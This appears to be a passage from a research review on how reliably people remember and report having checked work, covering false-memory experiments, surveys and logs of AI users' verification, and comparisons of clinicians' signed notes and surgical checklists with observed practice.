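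The fall from 62% to 26% suggests that many of the false claims in the first experiment came from the limited choice of answers. People who remembered an object but not what had happened to it could choose only "Yes, I performed it" or "No, I did not perform it". These percentages do not measure how often people in an office mistake an AI system's work for their own, because the actions were nearly identical except for the object, and participants in the second experiment recognised only 51% of their own actions as their own.

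Participants in the second experiment made the opposite error just as often, attributing 26% of their own actions to SAM. Lange and colleagues found a similar pattern in people who took turns with a partner to form letters and shapes with their bodies. The next day, those who tried to repeat their own actions included an average of 8.3 of their partner's, and those who tried to repeat their partner's included 7.7 of their own. So adults do not seem especially prone to taking credit for what others did. An officer could as easily remember making a check that the software made as credit the software with one they made.

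This symmetry also bears on whether the findings apply to desk work. Lindner and colleagues favour the theory that watching an action activates the brain's programme for that movement, and that the observer later mistakes this activation for a trace of having performed the action. If that were the whole explanation, the findings would have little to do with reading a payslip. But when Lange and colleagues occupied people's motor systems with a second task while they watched, false claims did not fall as the theory predicts. Earlier experiments had found a reduction, so the question remains open. Neszmélyi and Pfister consider the theory compatible with source monitoring, provided that movement traces help people tell actions from other events but not their own actions from someone else's.

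### When real checks become faint

Repetition can also weaken the memory of checks that a person did make. In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, van den Hout and Kindt (2003) wanted to explain why people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) keep doubting that they have turned off the stove after checking it many times. They ran three experiments, each with about 40 healthy volunteers, using a simulated gas stove on a computer screen.

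van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues (2017), in *OCD-like checking in the lab*, describe the procedure. Participants used a mouse to turn on, turn off and check three of the stove's six rings. In the first two experiments, they then said which rings they had checked and rated how confident they were and how vivid and detailed the memory was. One group repeated the stove task through some 20 trials, while the other did the same with light bulbs. Both groups then checked the stove again and answered the questions about that last check. Those who had kept checking the stove could still name the right rings, but their memories were much less vivid and detailed, and they trusted them less. The light-bulb group showed no such change.

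Van den Hout and Kindt attribute this to familiarity. A person who has checked a stove 20 times pays more attention to what the act means and less to how the stove looks, so there is less to remember. *Repeated checking really does cause memory distrust* found the same loss of confidence, vividness and detail in 50 students who used a real stove or kitchen tap. Across 28 experiments with 1,662 people, van den Hout and colleagues estimated that repeated checking lowers confidence by 0.89 standard deviations, a large effect, and vividness and detail by similar amounts. Accuracy also fell, by 0.34 standard deviations in the 17 experiments that allowed the comparison. A later analysis with 2,180 people, *Memory confidence and memory accuracy deterioration following repeated checking* (Abbasi Jondani, Yazdkhasti and Abedi, 2023), put the loss of confidence at 0.87 standard deviations and the loss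 of accuracy at only 0.21. It also found signs that journals had favoured positive results.

An officer on the thirtieth refusal of the afternoon is in a similar position to the stove group. Even if they compare the payslips properly, they may later remember little more than having done so, and a comparison they only planned or assumed could leave much the same impression. A supervisor who takes a vague account as a sign that no check took place could therefore be wrong about the officers who check most. However, the stove experiments do not show how often people invent a check, because everyone in them had just made one and was asked which rings they had checked, not whether they had checked any.

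### What an answer of "yes" is worth

In a simplified model, the officer's answer combines recollection and guessing. With probability *d*, the officer truly recollects whether they made the check. Otherwise, they guess "checked" with probability *g*. This may not feel like guessing to the officer, because a step in the routine can come to mind as a memory.

An officer who did not check will say "checked" only if they fail to recollect the case and guess "checked", which has probability (1 − *d*)*g*. An officer who did check will say it if they recollect checking, or if they fail to recollect it and guess "checked", which gives a total probability of *d* + (1 − *d*)*g*. Suppose *d* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.9, invented values for someone with a weak memory of the case and a strong habit of checking. The officer who did not check then says "checked" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the officer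 who did check says it with probability 0.4 + 0.54 = 0.94.

How often a "yes" is true also depends on how many cases officers really check. If they check half, true answers make up 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47 of all cases and false ones 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.27, so a "yes" is true 0.47/0.74, or about 64%, of the time. If they check only a fifth, it is true about 30% of the time. The same calculation works for "no":

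| Share of cases officers check | Chance of a check after "yes" | Chance of a check after "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 64% | 12% |
| 95% | 97% | 71% |

With these values, a "no" changes the estimate far more than a "yes" does. The last row describes the conscientious officer, whose routine is most likely to make them remember a check they did not make. That officer's "yes" is nearly always true, but the supervisor could have relied almost as well on the officer's habits without asking.

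The likelihood ratio for a "yes" is 1 + *d*/((1 − *d*)*g*), or about 1.7 here. If *g* stayed the same, *d* would have to be about 0.94 for the ratio to reach 20. Making officers more cautious helps less. If *g* fell to 0.3 and officers checked half the cases, a "yes" would be true 76% of the time, but officers would fail to report 42% of the checks they had made.

In the payslip case, assuming that checks catch 80% of such errors, learning that the refusal was wrong had lowered the probability that a check was made to about 17%. If *d* and *g* are the same for these cases, the officer's "yes" raises it only to about 26%.

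The model treats recollecting a check and recollecting its absence as equally likely, which is generous because an officer may not notice failing to open a payslip. If an officer who skipped the check recollects skipping it only one time in ten, they will say "checked" with probability 0.81. When officers check half the cases, an answer of "checked" is then true about 54% of the time.

The results from Lindner and colleagues give some idea of realistic values, at least for students and household objects. Fitting the model to the averages for the 20 students gives *d* = 0.40 and *g* = 0.10 for actions without a video, and *d* = 0.52 and *g* = 0.56 for actions with one. The video increased guessing (*g*) much more than recollection (*d*). A value of 0.9 for *g* is higher than either estimate, so using it assumes that years of routine bias guesses towards "checked" more than a few videos do.

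People can also become more or less willing to answer "yes" while their memory stays the same. Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*, gave some of their 622 participants false feedback about a memory test. Those told that they tended to remember things that had not happened became less willing to say they recognised an item, and those told that they tended to forget became more willing. A supervisor's question could influence an officer in a similar way.

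### Accurate, incomplete and doubted memories

Much of the same research gives a more favourable picture of memory. When they were shown no video, the students in the experiment by Lindner and colleagues failed to report more than half of the actions they had performed, but they rarely claimed to have performed actions they had only read about. In *The Paradoxical Effect of Repeated Body Checking on Subjective Uncertainty*, about 95% of participants correctly recalled the last body part or object they had checked, and repeated checking made no significant difference. But these were easy questions about something that had just happened, whereas an officer has to answer questions about one file out of more than a thousand.

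Researchers also disagree about how common false memories of actions are. According to Neszmélyi and Pfister, earlier studies found that people claimed to have performed between 12% and 44% of the actions they had watched. They doubt that all of those claims were memory errors, because the tests asked only about the first phase of the experiment and offered no way of saying "I saw someone else do it". Some studies of imagination measure only confidence that an event happened, not memory of it. People can also keep a memory they no longer believe. In *Creating nonbelieved memories for bizarre actions using an imagination inflation procedure*, this happened to some participants after researchers told them that they had not performed an action they remembered performing. A supervisor who asks "Do you remember checking?" and then "Do you think you checked?" may get different answers, both of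 which may be honest.

Other people doubt checks they did make. Memory distrust is a low opinion of one's own memory, and Dudek and Polczyk (2025), in *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, distinguish the fear of forgetting things that happened from the fear of remembering things that did not. A distrustful officer has a low *g*. With *d* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.1, they would report only 46% of the checks they had made, but would claim only 6% of those they had skipped. Their "yes" would be better evidence than a confident colleague's, although they would look less careful. It is less clear whether distrust protects people from forming false memories. Dudek and Polczyk asked 279 people to imagine childhood events, and those who generally distrusted their memory became neither more nor less convinced that the events had happened.

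False memories seem rare in aviation records, which might suggest that they hardly matter in skilled work. Nowinski and colleagues read 1,299 reports, a random fifth of those that airline staff submitted in 2001 to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary US scheme. They identified 75 memory failures by pilots, and 74 of these were forgotten intentions, such as failing to reset an altimeter. The other was a source error, in which a crew recalled another crew's clearance as their own.

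Dismukes warns against reading the 74 out of 75 as the true proportion. Pilots gain some immunity by reporting, so they tend to report errors that could get them into trouble. The categories also overlap, since a crew that forgets to set the flaps may later believe it set them, and the researchers would count this as a forgotten intention. Above all, pilots cannot report false memories they do not suspect, so a pilot who wrongly remembers resetting the altimeter will not report a memory failure unless something exposes the mistake. Most of the crews who landed without clearance found out shortly after landing, when they went to switch to the ground controller's frequency and saw that the radio was still on the approach controller's. A benefits officer who skips checking the payslips may hear nothing more about it unless the applicant appeals.

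## What AI users say they check and what their activity shows

### Remembering who had the idea

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested memory for something closer to office work than shaking bottles and breaking toothpicks, as people did in the experiments on action memory. The 184 participants were US and UK adults, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. They came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about every idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in all four combinations. When they used it, they pasted in its text and could edit it only by deleting words.

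About six days later, the researchers showed participants their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. Participants said whether they remembered working on each sentence. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea, and written the sentence, on their own or with AI. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would be about remembering their earlier work. The researchers estimated these rates of correct answers:

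| Who produced what | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Person did both | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI's idea, person's sentence | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person's idea, AI's sentence | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI did both | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The paper also describes the largest fall, from 92.4% to 37.7%, as a 95% drop in the odds of a correct answer. Both figures are right, but a 95% drop sounds larger than a fall of 54.7 percentage points.

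With two possible answers, 37.7% is below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants who had written the sentence themselves claimed about 62% of the chatbot's ideas as their own. One likely reason is that the test showed them only the sentence, so if they recognised it as theirs, they could infer that the idea was theirs too. The same inference would explain why they credited the chatbot with 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence. It would also give the right answer whenever the idea and the sentence came from the same source.

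Participants' confidence was little help in spotting these errors. It averaged 80 out of 100 for the chatbot's ideas they had written up themselves, and 85 when they had done everything alone. For ideas in mixed work, they were not measurably more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Afterwards they overestimated their scores by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Those who thought they had done well on the ideas scored hardly better than the rest.

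Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a model that separates memory from guessing, much like the model of the benefits officer's "yes". Participants had a 0.86 probability of recognising a sentence they had worked on. When they recognised it, they had a 0.39 probability of remembering the source of the idea and a 0.62 probability of remembering the source of the sentence. When they had forgotten the source, they guessed "AI" for 43% of ideas and 60% of sentences.

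These values show how strongly a claim of authorship is evidence of actual authorship. A participant would claim their own idea with probability 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.57 = 0.74 and one of the chatbot's with probability 0.61 × 0.57 = 0.35, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. For sentences, the ratio is about 5. But the model uses the same probabilities for every item, and the researchers found that it could not reproduce how answers varied together from item to item. In the table, the ratio is lower for ideas behind sentences that people wrote themselves. They claimed 92.4% of their own ideas and 62.3% of the chatbot's, a ratio of only 1.5, which is about as weak as the ratio for the pilots' reports of a second sign of fire.

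### From authorship to checking

This experiment measured memory of who wrote a text and did not require participants to compare the chatbot's text with anything. A benefits officer could correctly remember that the AI system wrote a summary and still falsely remember adding up the payslips. Many participants also said they had judged the source partly from tone, grammar or length. A reviewer trying to remember a check lacks such clues, because a check that finds nothing wrong usually leaves no text to examine.

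The result for mixed work is relevant because reviewing AI output always mixes a machine's work with a person's. An officer who wrote the refusal letter might infer that they had also worked out the earnings it mentions. This would be a source-monitoring error, but nobody has tested whether people make this error about checks.

The 20 new sentences came closer to testing memory for an act that never took place. Participants said they remembered working on 39% of the new sentences about problems they had dealt with, and 18% of those about unfamiliar problems. The researchers had given the new sentences about familiar problems distinctive invented names, which should have made them easier to reject. An officer asked about one of many similar files also has to tell it apart from the others. However, "yes" was the right answer for two-thirds of the sentences, which may have encouraged participants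 to say it.

### What surveys ask and what a mouse records

Most AI users say they check at least some of the answers they get. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults in May 2025, all of whom used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Participants reported how often they took each of seven steps to verify a response, including searching online, reading the chatbot's sources, talking to a friend and asking the chatbot how confident it was. The researchers report that 94.7% verified answers some but not all of the time, while 39 people never did and 14 always did. Adding those 14 brings the share who verify at least sometimes to 96.1%.

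*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) found that 348 of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, or about 85%, said they cross-checked answers with outside sources, most often Google. The researchers recruited participants through social media and professional networks. About 95% were under 35, and most had a university-level education and used AI every day. The study counted anyone who named an outside source as a verifier, however rarely they used it.

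An open question produced a lower figure than the one Warren and colleagues found. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked people in a representative US sample of 1,503 whether they checked AI results, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave usable answers, 75% said they checked at least sometimes. Both surveys took place in May 2025, but this one was not limited to monthly users, so the question's wording may not fully explain the difference.

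Recorded mouse movements suggest that far fewer people check than say they do. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates ask nine chatbots questions, such as why leaves change colour in the autumn, and judge the accuracy of the answers. The researchers did not mention references in their instructions, but recorded when participants hovered over or clicked on one. Both rates stayed below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

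The two studies measured different things, so the gap between 95% and 25% is not a measure of false memory. Nobody asked the 12 students what they remembered checking or recorded what the 1,000 survey respondents did. The survey covered all of a person's chatbot use, including questions about health or money, while the students answered questions that other people had chosen. A student who already knew why leaves change colour had little reason to open a reference. The click rates are also hard to interpret because ChatGPT gave about 9.5 references per answer. If the click rate is a share of references, a student who opened one reference for every answer would have a click rate of only about 11%.

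Even if all the survey respondents told the truth, they could have checked very few answers. If each had received 50 answers and had a 6.3% chance of checking each one, 96% of them would have checked at least one. A supervisor would learn almost nothing about a particular refusal from such a survey.

Other studies that observed people as they worked found more checking, at least by some participants. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) logged which sources participants opened while answering six questions with a chatbot available. Eighty-two people opened sources outside the AI system for all six questions, while 63 never did. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) observed people using web search and a chatbot. Some participants considered verification in every task, but five used no verification tactics. When people differ this much, an average rate of checking describes few of them well.

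Checking sources often helped people avoid a chatbot's errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and had checked sources in seven of those cases. But in four of the 30 cases where they checked sources, their final answer still agreed with ChatGPT's wrong one. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) tracked when people used a mouse to check citations in 1,976 chatbot answers, and found that they trusted an answer less when they checked its citations. Doubt may have prompted the checks or resulted from them. If doubt usually comes first, people will tend to miss errors that look plausible.

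Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people handle false AI output. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the output, but few measured whether people verified it.

### Asking and observing the same people

To find out whether people describe their own checking accurately, researchers have to both observe and question them. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, did this with 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, and then gave an interview. The researchers labelled certain passages as written by an AI tool, although people had written all of the code. Only some participants saw the label on a given passage, so the researchers could measure the label's effect.

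Many participants said that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. They did look at it for longer, and on one complex passage of 25 lines the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. But the average distance their eyes jumped between points did not change measurably. The researchers treat short jumps as a sign of close reading, so they conclude that participants were no more thorough despite the extra time.

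This is weak evidence that the participants misremembered. By "more thoroughly" they may have meant "for longer", which was true on average. Eye jumps are an indirect measure, because someone can think hard about a line without changing how they scan it. The paper compares the interviews with the average effect of the label, and does not count how many individuals claimed greater care than their own eye movements showed. Of the 32 participants, 20 said that the label had not changed how they reviewed code, but the researchers saw that even these people tended to give labelled passages some extra attention. Some participants may therefore have described their reviews as more uniform than they were.

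In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) observed ten biologists who study how cells are arranged in tissue. Each used Claude Science, an AI system that writes and runs analysis code, on their own data for about an hour. The researchers used screen recordings, audio and notes to code which resources the biologists consulted, and a questionnaire to ask the biologists how much they had relied on each one.

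As a group, the biologists accurately described which resources they used. They said they relied most on images, followed by the other four resources in the same order as in the coded sessions. A random ordering would match only once in 120 times. This agreement is weaker evidence of how carefully they used those resources. The biologists rated ten stages of analysis and called it essential to inspect the AI's result in 75 of 100 ratings. In the sessions, the researchers classed 104 of 209 coded moments as brief glances and 75 as close inspections. In another eight, a biologist moved on without inspecting an available result.

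These figures are consistent, since a glance is a kind of inspection and the ratings were about what ought to happen. However, one biologist's answers did differ from what they had done. They accepted some unusually large cells as normal for the tissue during the session, but named large cells in the questionnaire as a reason to question a result.

The other recent comparisons concern how people use AI rather than whether they check it. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people described how they used chatbots and then donated their chat histories. Only 12 of 52 correctly named the role in which they used a chatbot most, and they tended to underreport using it as an oracle, for example to make a decision. The students in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) were broadly accurate about what they had used ChatGPT for, but they underreported drafting and editing.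 In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), teachers in Sierra Leone instead reported more use of a chatbot than its logs recorded. But 40% of those asked said they had shared their phones so that colleagues could use it, so some of the extra use they reported may be real.

None of these studies asked people whether they had made a particular check and then looked for that check in a record.

### Why reports and records might differ

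People may want to look careful. Oyemike and colleagues warn that their respondents may have overstated how much they verified, and call for studies that add behavioural data. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) gives reasons why students might hide their use of AI, such as the risk to their reputation. The errors in the usage studies fit this explanation, because students have reason to play down drafting with ChatGPT, and teachers may want to show that they value a tool they were given. Yet many people admit that they don't check. In *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 researchers said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. One respondent to Kelley and colleagues said that, "out of laziness", they had never checked AI results.

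There is stronger evidence that people disagree about what counts as checking. Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer, 669 said they checked, but only 226 described comparing the output with other sources. Some of the rest probably did so without mentioning it. Others may have reread the answer and searched only if something seemed wrong, which would not count as verification in the sense used here. Skilled reviewers also do much of their checking in their heads, which a log of clicks would not record. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, and 55% said that their own reasoning through critical cases was sufficient evidence for approving AI-written code.

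The definition of verification can change the measured rate even when the data don't depend on anyone's memory. *Soei* (2026) analysed records of AI coding agents, which often test their own work. With a definition based on standard software tests, 42.1% of the agents' code changes appeared to lack verification. When the researchers also counted actions such as running the edited program or opening the page in a browser, the figure fell by two-fifths, to 25.1%.

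A person may also generalise from a few memorable checks. Few people can count how many chatbot answers they have verified, so they have to estimate when asked "how often". In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% said that important subjects prompted them to double-check, and a check on a medicine is easier to remember than ten unchecked recipes. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found a similar problem with predictions. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. This suggests that people may answer general questions about themselves based on how they see themselves. Such an answer would be accurate for people who check everything or nothing.

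False memory has the least direct support of the four explanations. The AI Memory Gap experiment shows that people can confidently misremember their part in work done with a chatbot, but it did not involve checks. Hugie and colleagues studied biologists using Claude Science, which includes a second AI that reviews the analysis. Seven biologists said they had seen the second AI's comments, but nine rated how much seeing them had increased their trust, although the questionnaire let them answer "not applicable". At least two people therefore rated the effect of something they had not reported seeing. They may have misremembered, or they may have rated how they would feel if they saw such comments.

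Loose definitions and questions about whether people "ever" check could explain the entire gap between the surveys and the mouse study, without any false memory. False memory could still be common, because neither kind of study could have detected it.

### Separating the explanations

An experiment could separate the four explanations by asking people about particular checks whose occurrence the researchers had recorded. Participants would review 40 AI-drafted benefit refusals under enough time pressure to make most of them skip some payslips. Researchers would record the whole screen, so that they also captured checks made outside the review software. They would then vary the questions:

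| Explanation | What the researchers would vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to look careful | Tell half the participants that a recording exists and pay them for accurate answers | That half makes fewer false claims |
| Different ideas of checking | Ask half "Did you check this file?" and half "Did you open the payslips and add them up?" | The specific question produces fewer false claims |
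| Generalising from a few checks | Ask everyone for a total, and then about each file | The total is higher than the number of files they say they checked |
| False memory | Question half immediately and half a week later | False claims persist despite payment and specific wording, and become more common after a week |

Participants would need to be able to answer "I don't remember", and the test should include files they had never seen. If they claimed to have checked those files as often as the ones they had skipped, their claims would probably reflect a habit of saying "yes" more than memory of the files. Researchers would also have to count how many real checks participants reported, because if payment reduced true and false claims alike, it might have made participants more cautious without making them more honest.

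The most informative group would be the people who were paid, answered the specific question and waited a week. If 100 of them each skipped ten checks and falsely claimed to have done 10% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers. Testing all eight combinations of payment, wording and delay would take about 800 participants, fewer than Warren and colleagues surveyed.

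## How far signed statements of checking match what was done

Medical researchers have compared clinicians' signed records with what the clinicians did, a comparison missing from research on AI users. Clinicians sign for much of their work. A doctor's note lists the symptoms asked about and the parts of the body examined, and a nurse ticks off the safety checks for an operation. An observer or a recording in the room can show how many of those steps took place. Most of these studies predate AI drafting or leave it out, so they are evidence about the reliability of signed statements, not about automation bias.

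### Notes of questions and examinations

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, followed nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient encounters at two teaching hospitals. The physicians were fully licensed and believed they were in a time-and-motion study. Observers noted each examination on a standard form and recorded the conversation. The researchers then compared these records with two parts of the signed note, the review of systems (questions about symptoms in up to 14 groups) and the physical examination.

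The recordings supported 38.5% of the symptom groups that physicians had documented, and observers confirmed 53.2% of the body systems documented as examined. The median note covered 14 symptom groups, while the median conversation covered five.

One phrase accounts for much of the shortfall in the review of systems. In 97 of 177 notes, the physician wrote that all other systems were negative, or an equivalent, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14 groups. Ignoring the phrase raises the supported share to 54.2%. Physicians asked about a median of five groups when they used the phrase and four when they listed every group separately, so notes with the phrase claimed much more questioning even though the amount of questioning was nearly the same.

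The documented examinations that observers did not see were mostly ones with little bearing on the patient's complaint:

| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen and genitourinary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal or genitourinary problem | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

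If a patient came in with stomach pain, the physician had almost certainly done a documented abdominal examination but probably had not done a documented throat examination, though the same signature covered both. An inquiry into a missed diagnosis may well depend on entries like the one for the throat, because a physician is most likely to miss a problem in a part of the body that nobody was worried about.

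Two observers who watched the same 53 patients agreed on 96.8% of examinations, but both could have missed the same brief one. If observers missed a tenth of the examinations that took place, the confirmed share would rise from 53% to 59%. They would have had to miss nearly half to account for all the unconfirmed examinations. The researchers also resolved doubtful cases in the physicians' favour. But an audio recording would not show whether a physician had read about a symptom in a triage note. Three of the original 12 physicians withdrew their data over privacy concerns once they learned the study's real purpose, and it is unknown whether their notes were better or worse.

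An observer in the room may also change how a physician behaves. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, avoided this by sending actors who posed as patients and secretly recorded their visits. The 59 primary care clinicians in New Jersey had agreed to four such visits over 18 months but did not know which patients were actors. Across 217 visits, the researchers checked whether each expected task, such as screening for depression, could be heard on the recording and whether it appeared in the note. They called a task "fictitious" if it appeared in the note but not on the recording.

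Fictitious documentation made up 18% of tasks in the first two visits. Clinicians then received a coaching call and a report on their own performance, which included how well their notes matched the recordings. In the next two visits the rate was 16%. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.74 makes the improvement look larger than two percentage points, partly because it compares fictitious entries with correct ones and clinicians were by then carrying out more of the expected tasks. There was no comparison group for the notes, so the feedback may not have caused the change.

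The 18% is a share of all the tasks the researchers looked for, including those that clinicians neither did nor documented, so it cannot be compared with the figures from Berdahl and colleagues. The rate changed strikingly little after clinicians learned that someone was comparing their notes with recordings. If most of the false entries had been deliberate, it would probably have fallen more.

Notes also leave out much that did happen. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, filmed 49 visits to clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Most of the issues that patients raised were missing from the notes, and nearly half of the notes contained information that reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not. The paper also describes an earlier study of 105 visits by actors, which found 181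 false findings and 455 omissions. With such notes, a supervisor would make more mistakes by treating every missing entry as proof of a missing check than by trusting every entry.

### A surgical checklist on file and on video

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has a team pause before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared the checklists filed for 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with video and sound from the operating room. On average, nurses had ticked 89% of the items, while the researchers saw the team complete 47%.

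The researchers counted an item as complete only if somebody said it aloud at the right stage, and this strict rule explains part of the gap. Staff did check the anaesthetic machine and the device that measures blood oxygen, but seldom said so. They also counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, though often too early for the count to show what was in the room when the surgeon closed the wound. A selection of items shows how differently the two records can relate:

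| Item | Said aloud at the right stage | Ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before incision | 45 | 45 |
| Patient's identity, before anaesthetic | 45 | 39 |
| Risk of aspiration | 30 | 31 |
| Count of needles, instruments and sponges | 15 | 42 |
| Team members introduce themselves | 3 | 43 |
| Patient correctly positioned | 0 | 43 |

In the row for the risk of aspiration, meaning that the patient might breathe in stomach contents, the checklist and the video agreed in only 26 of the 45 operations, although their totals were almost the same (31 and 30). These figures imply that nurses ticked the item in 21 of the 30 operations in which somebody raised the risk (70%) and in 10 of the 15 in which nobody did (67%). The likelihood ratio is 1.05, so a tick was almost no evidence that the team had discussed aspiration in that operation. A blank was no more informative, since the team had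 discussed the risk in nine of the 14 operations with no tick.

Because there were so few operations, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio is wide, from about 0.7 to 1.6. Even a ratio of 1.6 would raise a 50% estimate to only 62%. The same method gives a ratio of 1.2 for known allergies, but this is based on only eight operations in which nobody mentioned allergies. A hospital that audited only the totals could conclude that its checklist was accurate for both items.

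For the stage before the anaesthetic, the forms fell into two groups. On 31 forms, nurses had ticked nearly everything, and on the other 14 they had left most of the anaesthesia items blank. The videos show that no team completed more than 60% of that stage in any operation, so the split probably reflects two ways of filling in the form more than two kinds of operation.

Researchers who see only the paperwork can be much more trusting. Bekos, Bodner-Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, examined the charts of 103 operations in Vienna and found a checklist in 93% of them, though only 22% of the checklists were complete. They thought it "highly unlikely" that staff had ticked items without following the routine, but acknowledged that nobody had watched. In Copenhagen, staff often ticked some items without following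 the routine, even allowing for checks made silently or early.

A larger observational study broadly supports the Danish result. More than 90% of the Colorado hospitals that answered a survey reported using the checklist. Staff at ten hospitals then discreetly observed 854 operations for *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015). Teams confirmed the patient and the procedure in at least 95% of cases, but discussed expected blood loss in 19% and the likely length of the operation in 16%. Like the emergency physicians, they reliably performed the steps that seemed to matter for the case in front of them.

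### Two nurses and one opinion

A second signature implies that two people checked. At a children's hospital in Sydney, trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses independently, which meant that the first nurse should not mention details the second was supposed to verify, such as the drug or the dose.

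The nurses completed a double-check for 93.5% of these doses, but nearly all of these checks were what observers called primed, meaning that the first nurse had told the second at least one of the details. Only 36 doses (1%) received an independent check. The hospital's policy set out the procedure step by step, so vague instructions probably do not explain this, although some nurses may not have read the policy.

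Double-checked doses had about 72 errors per 100, compared with 71 per 100 for doses with an incomplete check or none. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds ratio for an error was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), which is compatible with primed checks cutting the odds of an error by about a third or raising them by about a fifth. Independent checks were too rare for a separate estimate. Errors were less likely when double-checking was optional and nurses chose to do it (odds ratio 0.71), perhaps because nurses asked for help when they were unsure.

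The observers recorded what nurses did and did not compare it with signatures. But a second signature would look the same whether or not the check was independent, so a manager who counted signatures could find over 90% compliance with a policy that nurses had followed for one dose in a hundred. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies, too, frequently measure adherence by whether nurses documented a second check, which doesn't show whether it was independent.

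A benefits office that added a second reviewer could repeat the pattern. If the first officer passed on the payslip file with the words "over the limit, just needs your approval", the second would start from the AI system's conclusion, and the file would have two approvals based on one unverified summary.

### How an honest signature becomes false

Some clinicians knowingly tick boxes for checks that nobody did. In interviews for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, several hospital staff said that colleagues marked the checklist as complete when the review was not. The medical studies also show several ways a signature can become false without deceit.

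If a physician forgets to examine a patient's throat, a blank form will have a gap, but a template pre-filled with normal findings will falsely record a normal throat examination unless the physician remembers to delete it. Clinicians at the Veterans Affairs clinics could insert such text, and Weiner and colleagues consider templates a likely cause of the unverifiable entries in the notes, though they did not compare notes written with and without templates.

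A single signature can also cover too many steps. Suppose a conscientious physician asks about each of 14 symptom groups 95% of the time, and that the lapses are independent. The physician will ask about all 14 in only 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, of encounters, so more than half of their signed statements that every group was negative would be at least partly false. When several people contribute to the record, the signer may be vouching for steps they never saw. In the emergency departments, both a trainee and a senior physician signed the final note, and at one hospital a scribe had usually helped to write it.

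When staff complete several checklist entries at once, they no longer tick each item as they do it. Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues (2018), in *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist*, observed 136 operations at a hospital in Graz, Austria. Once, staff ticked the items for the pause before incision during the earlier stage, when they could not yet have been true. Twice, the nurse ticked items although nobody had answered, and on two other occasions the nurse both asked and answered the question. In eight cases, a team performed the first stage but did not document it. A person who ticks a column of boxes together has to remember each step or assume it was done, and because the assumption will usually be right, the habit is hard to notice.

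Delay should make notes less accurate, since a clinician who writes a note in the evening depends on memory for what happened in the morning. There is little direct evidence of this. Clinicians in the Veterans Affairs study had 24 hours to finish a note, and Weiner and colleagues saw no clear relation between how promptly clinicians usually finished and how good their notes were. But the study included only 11 clinicians, so the researchers could easily have missed one.

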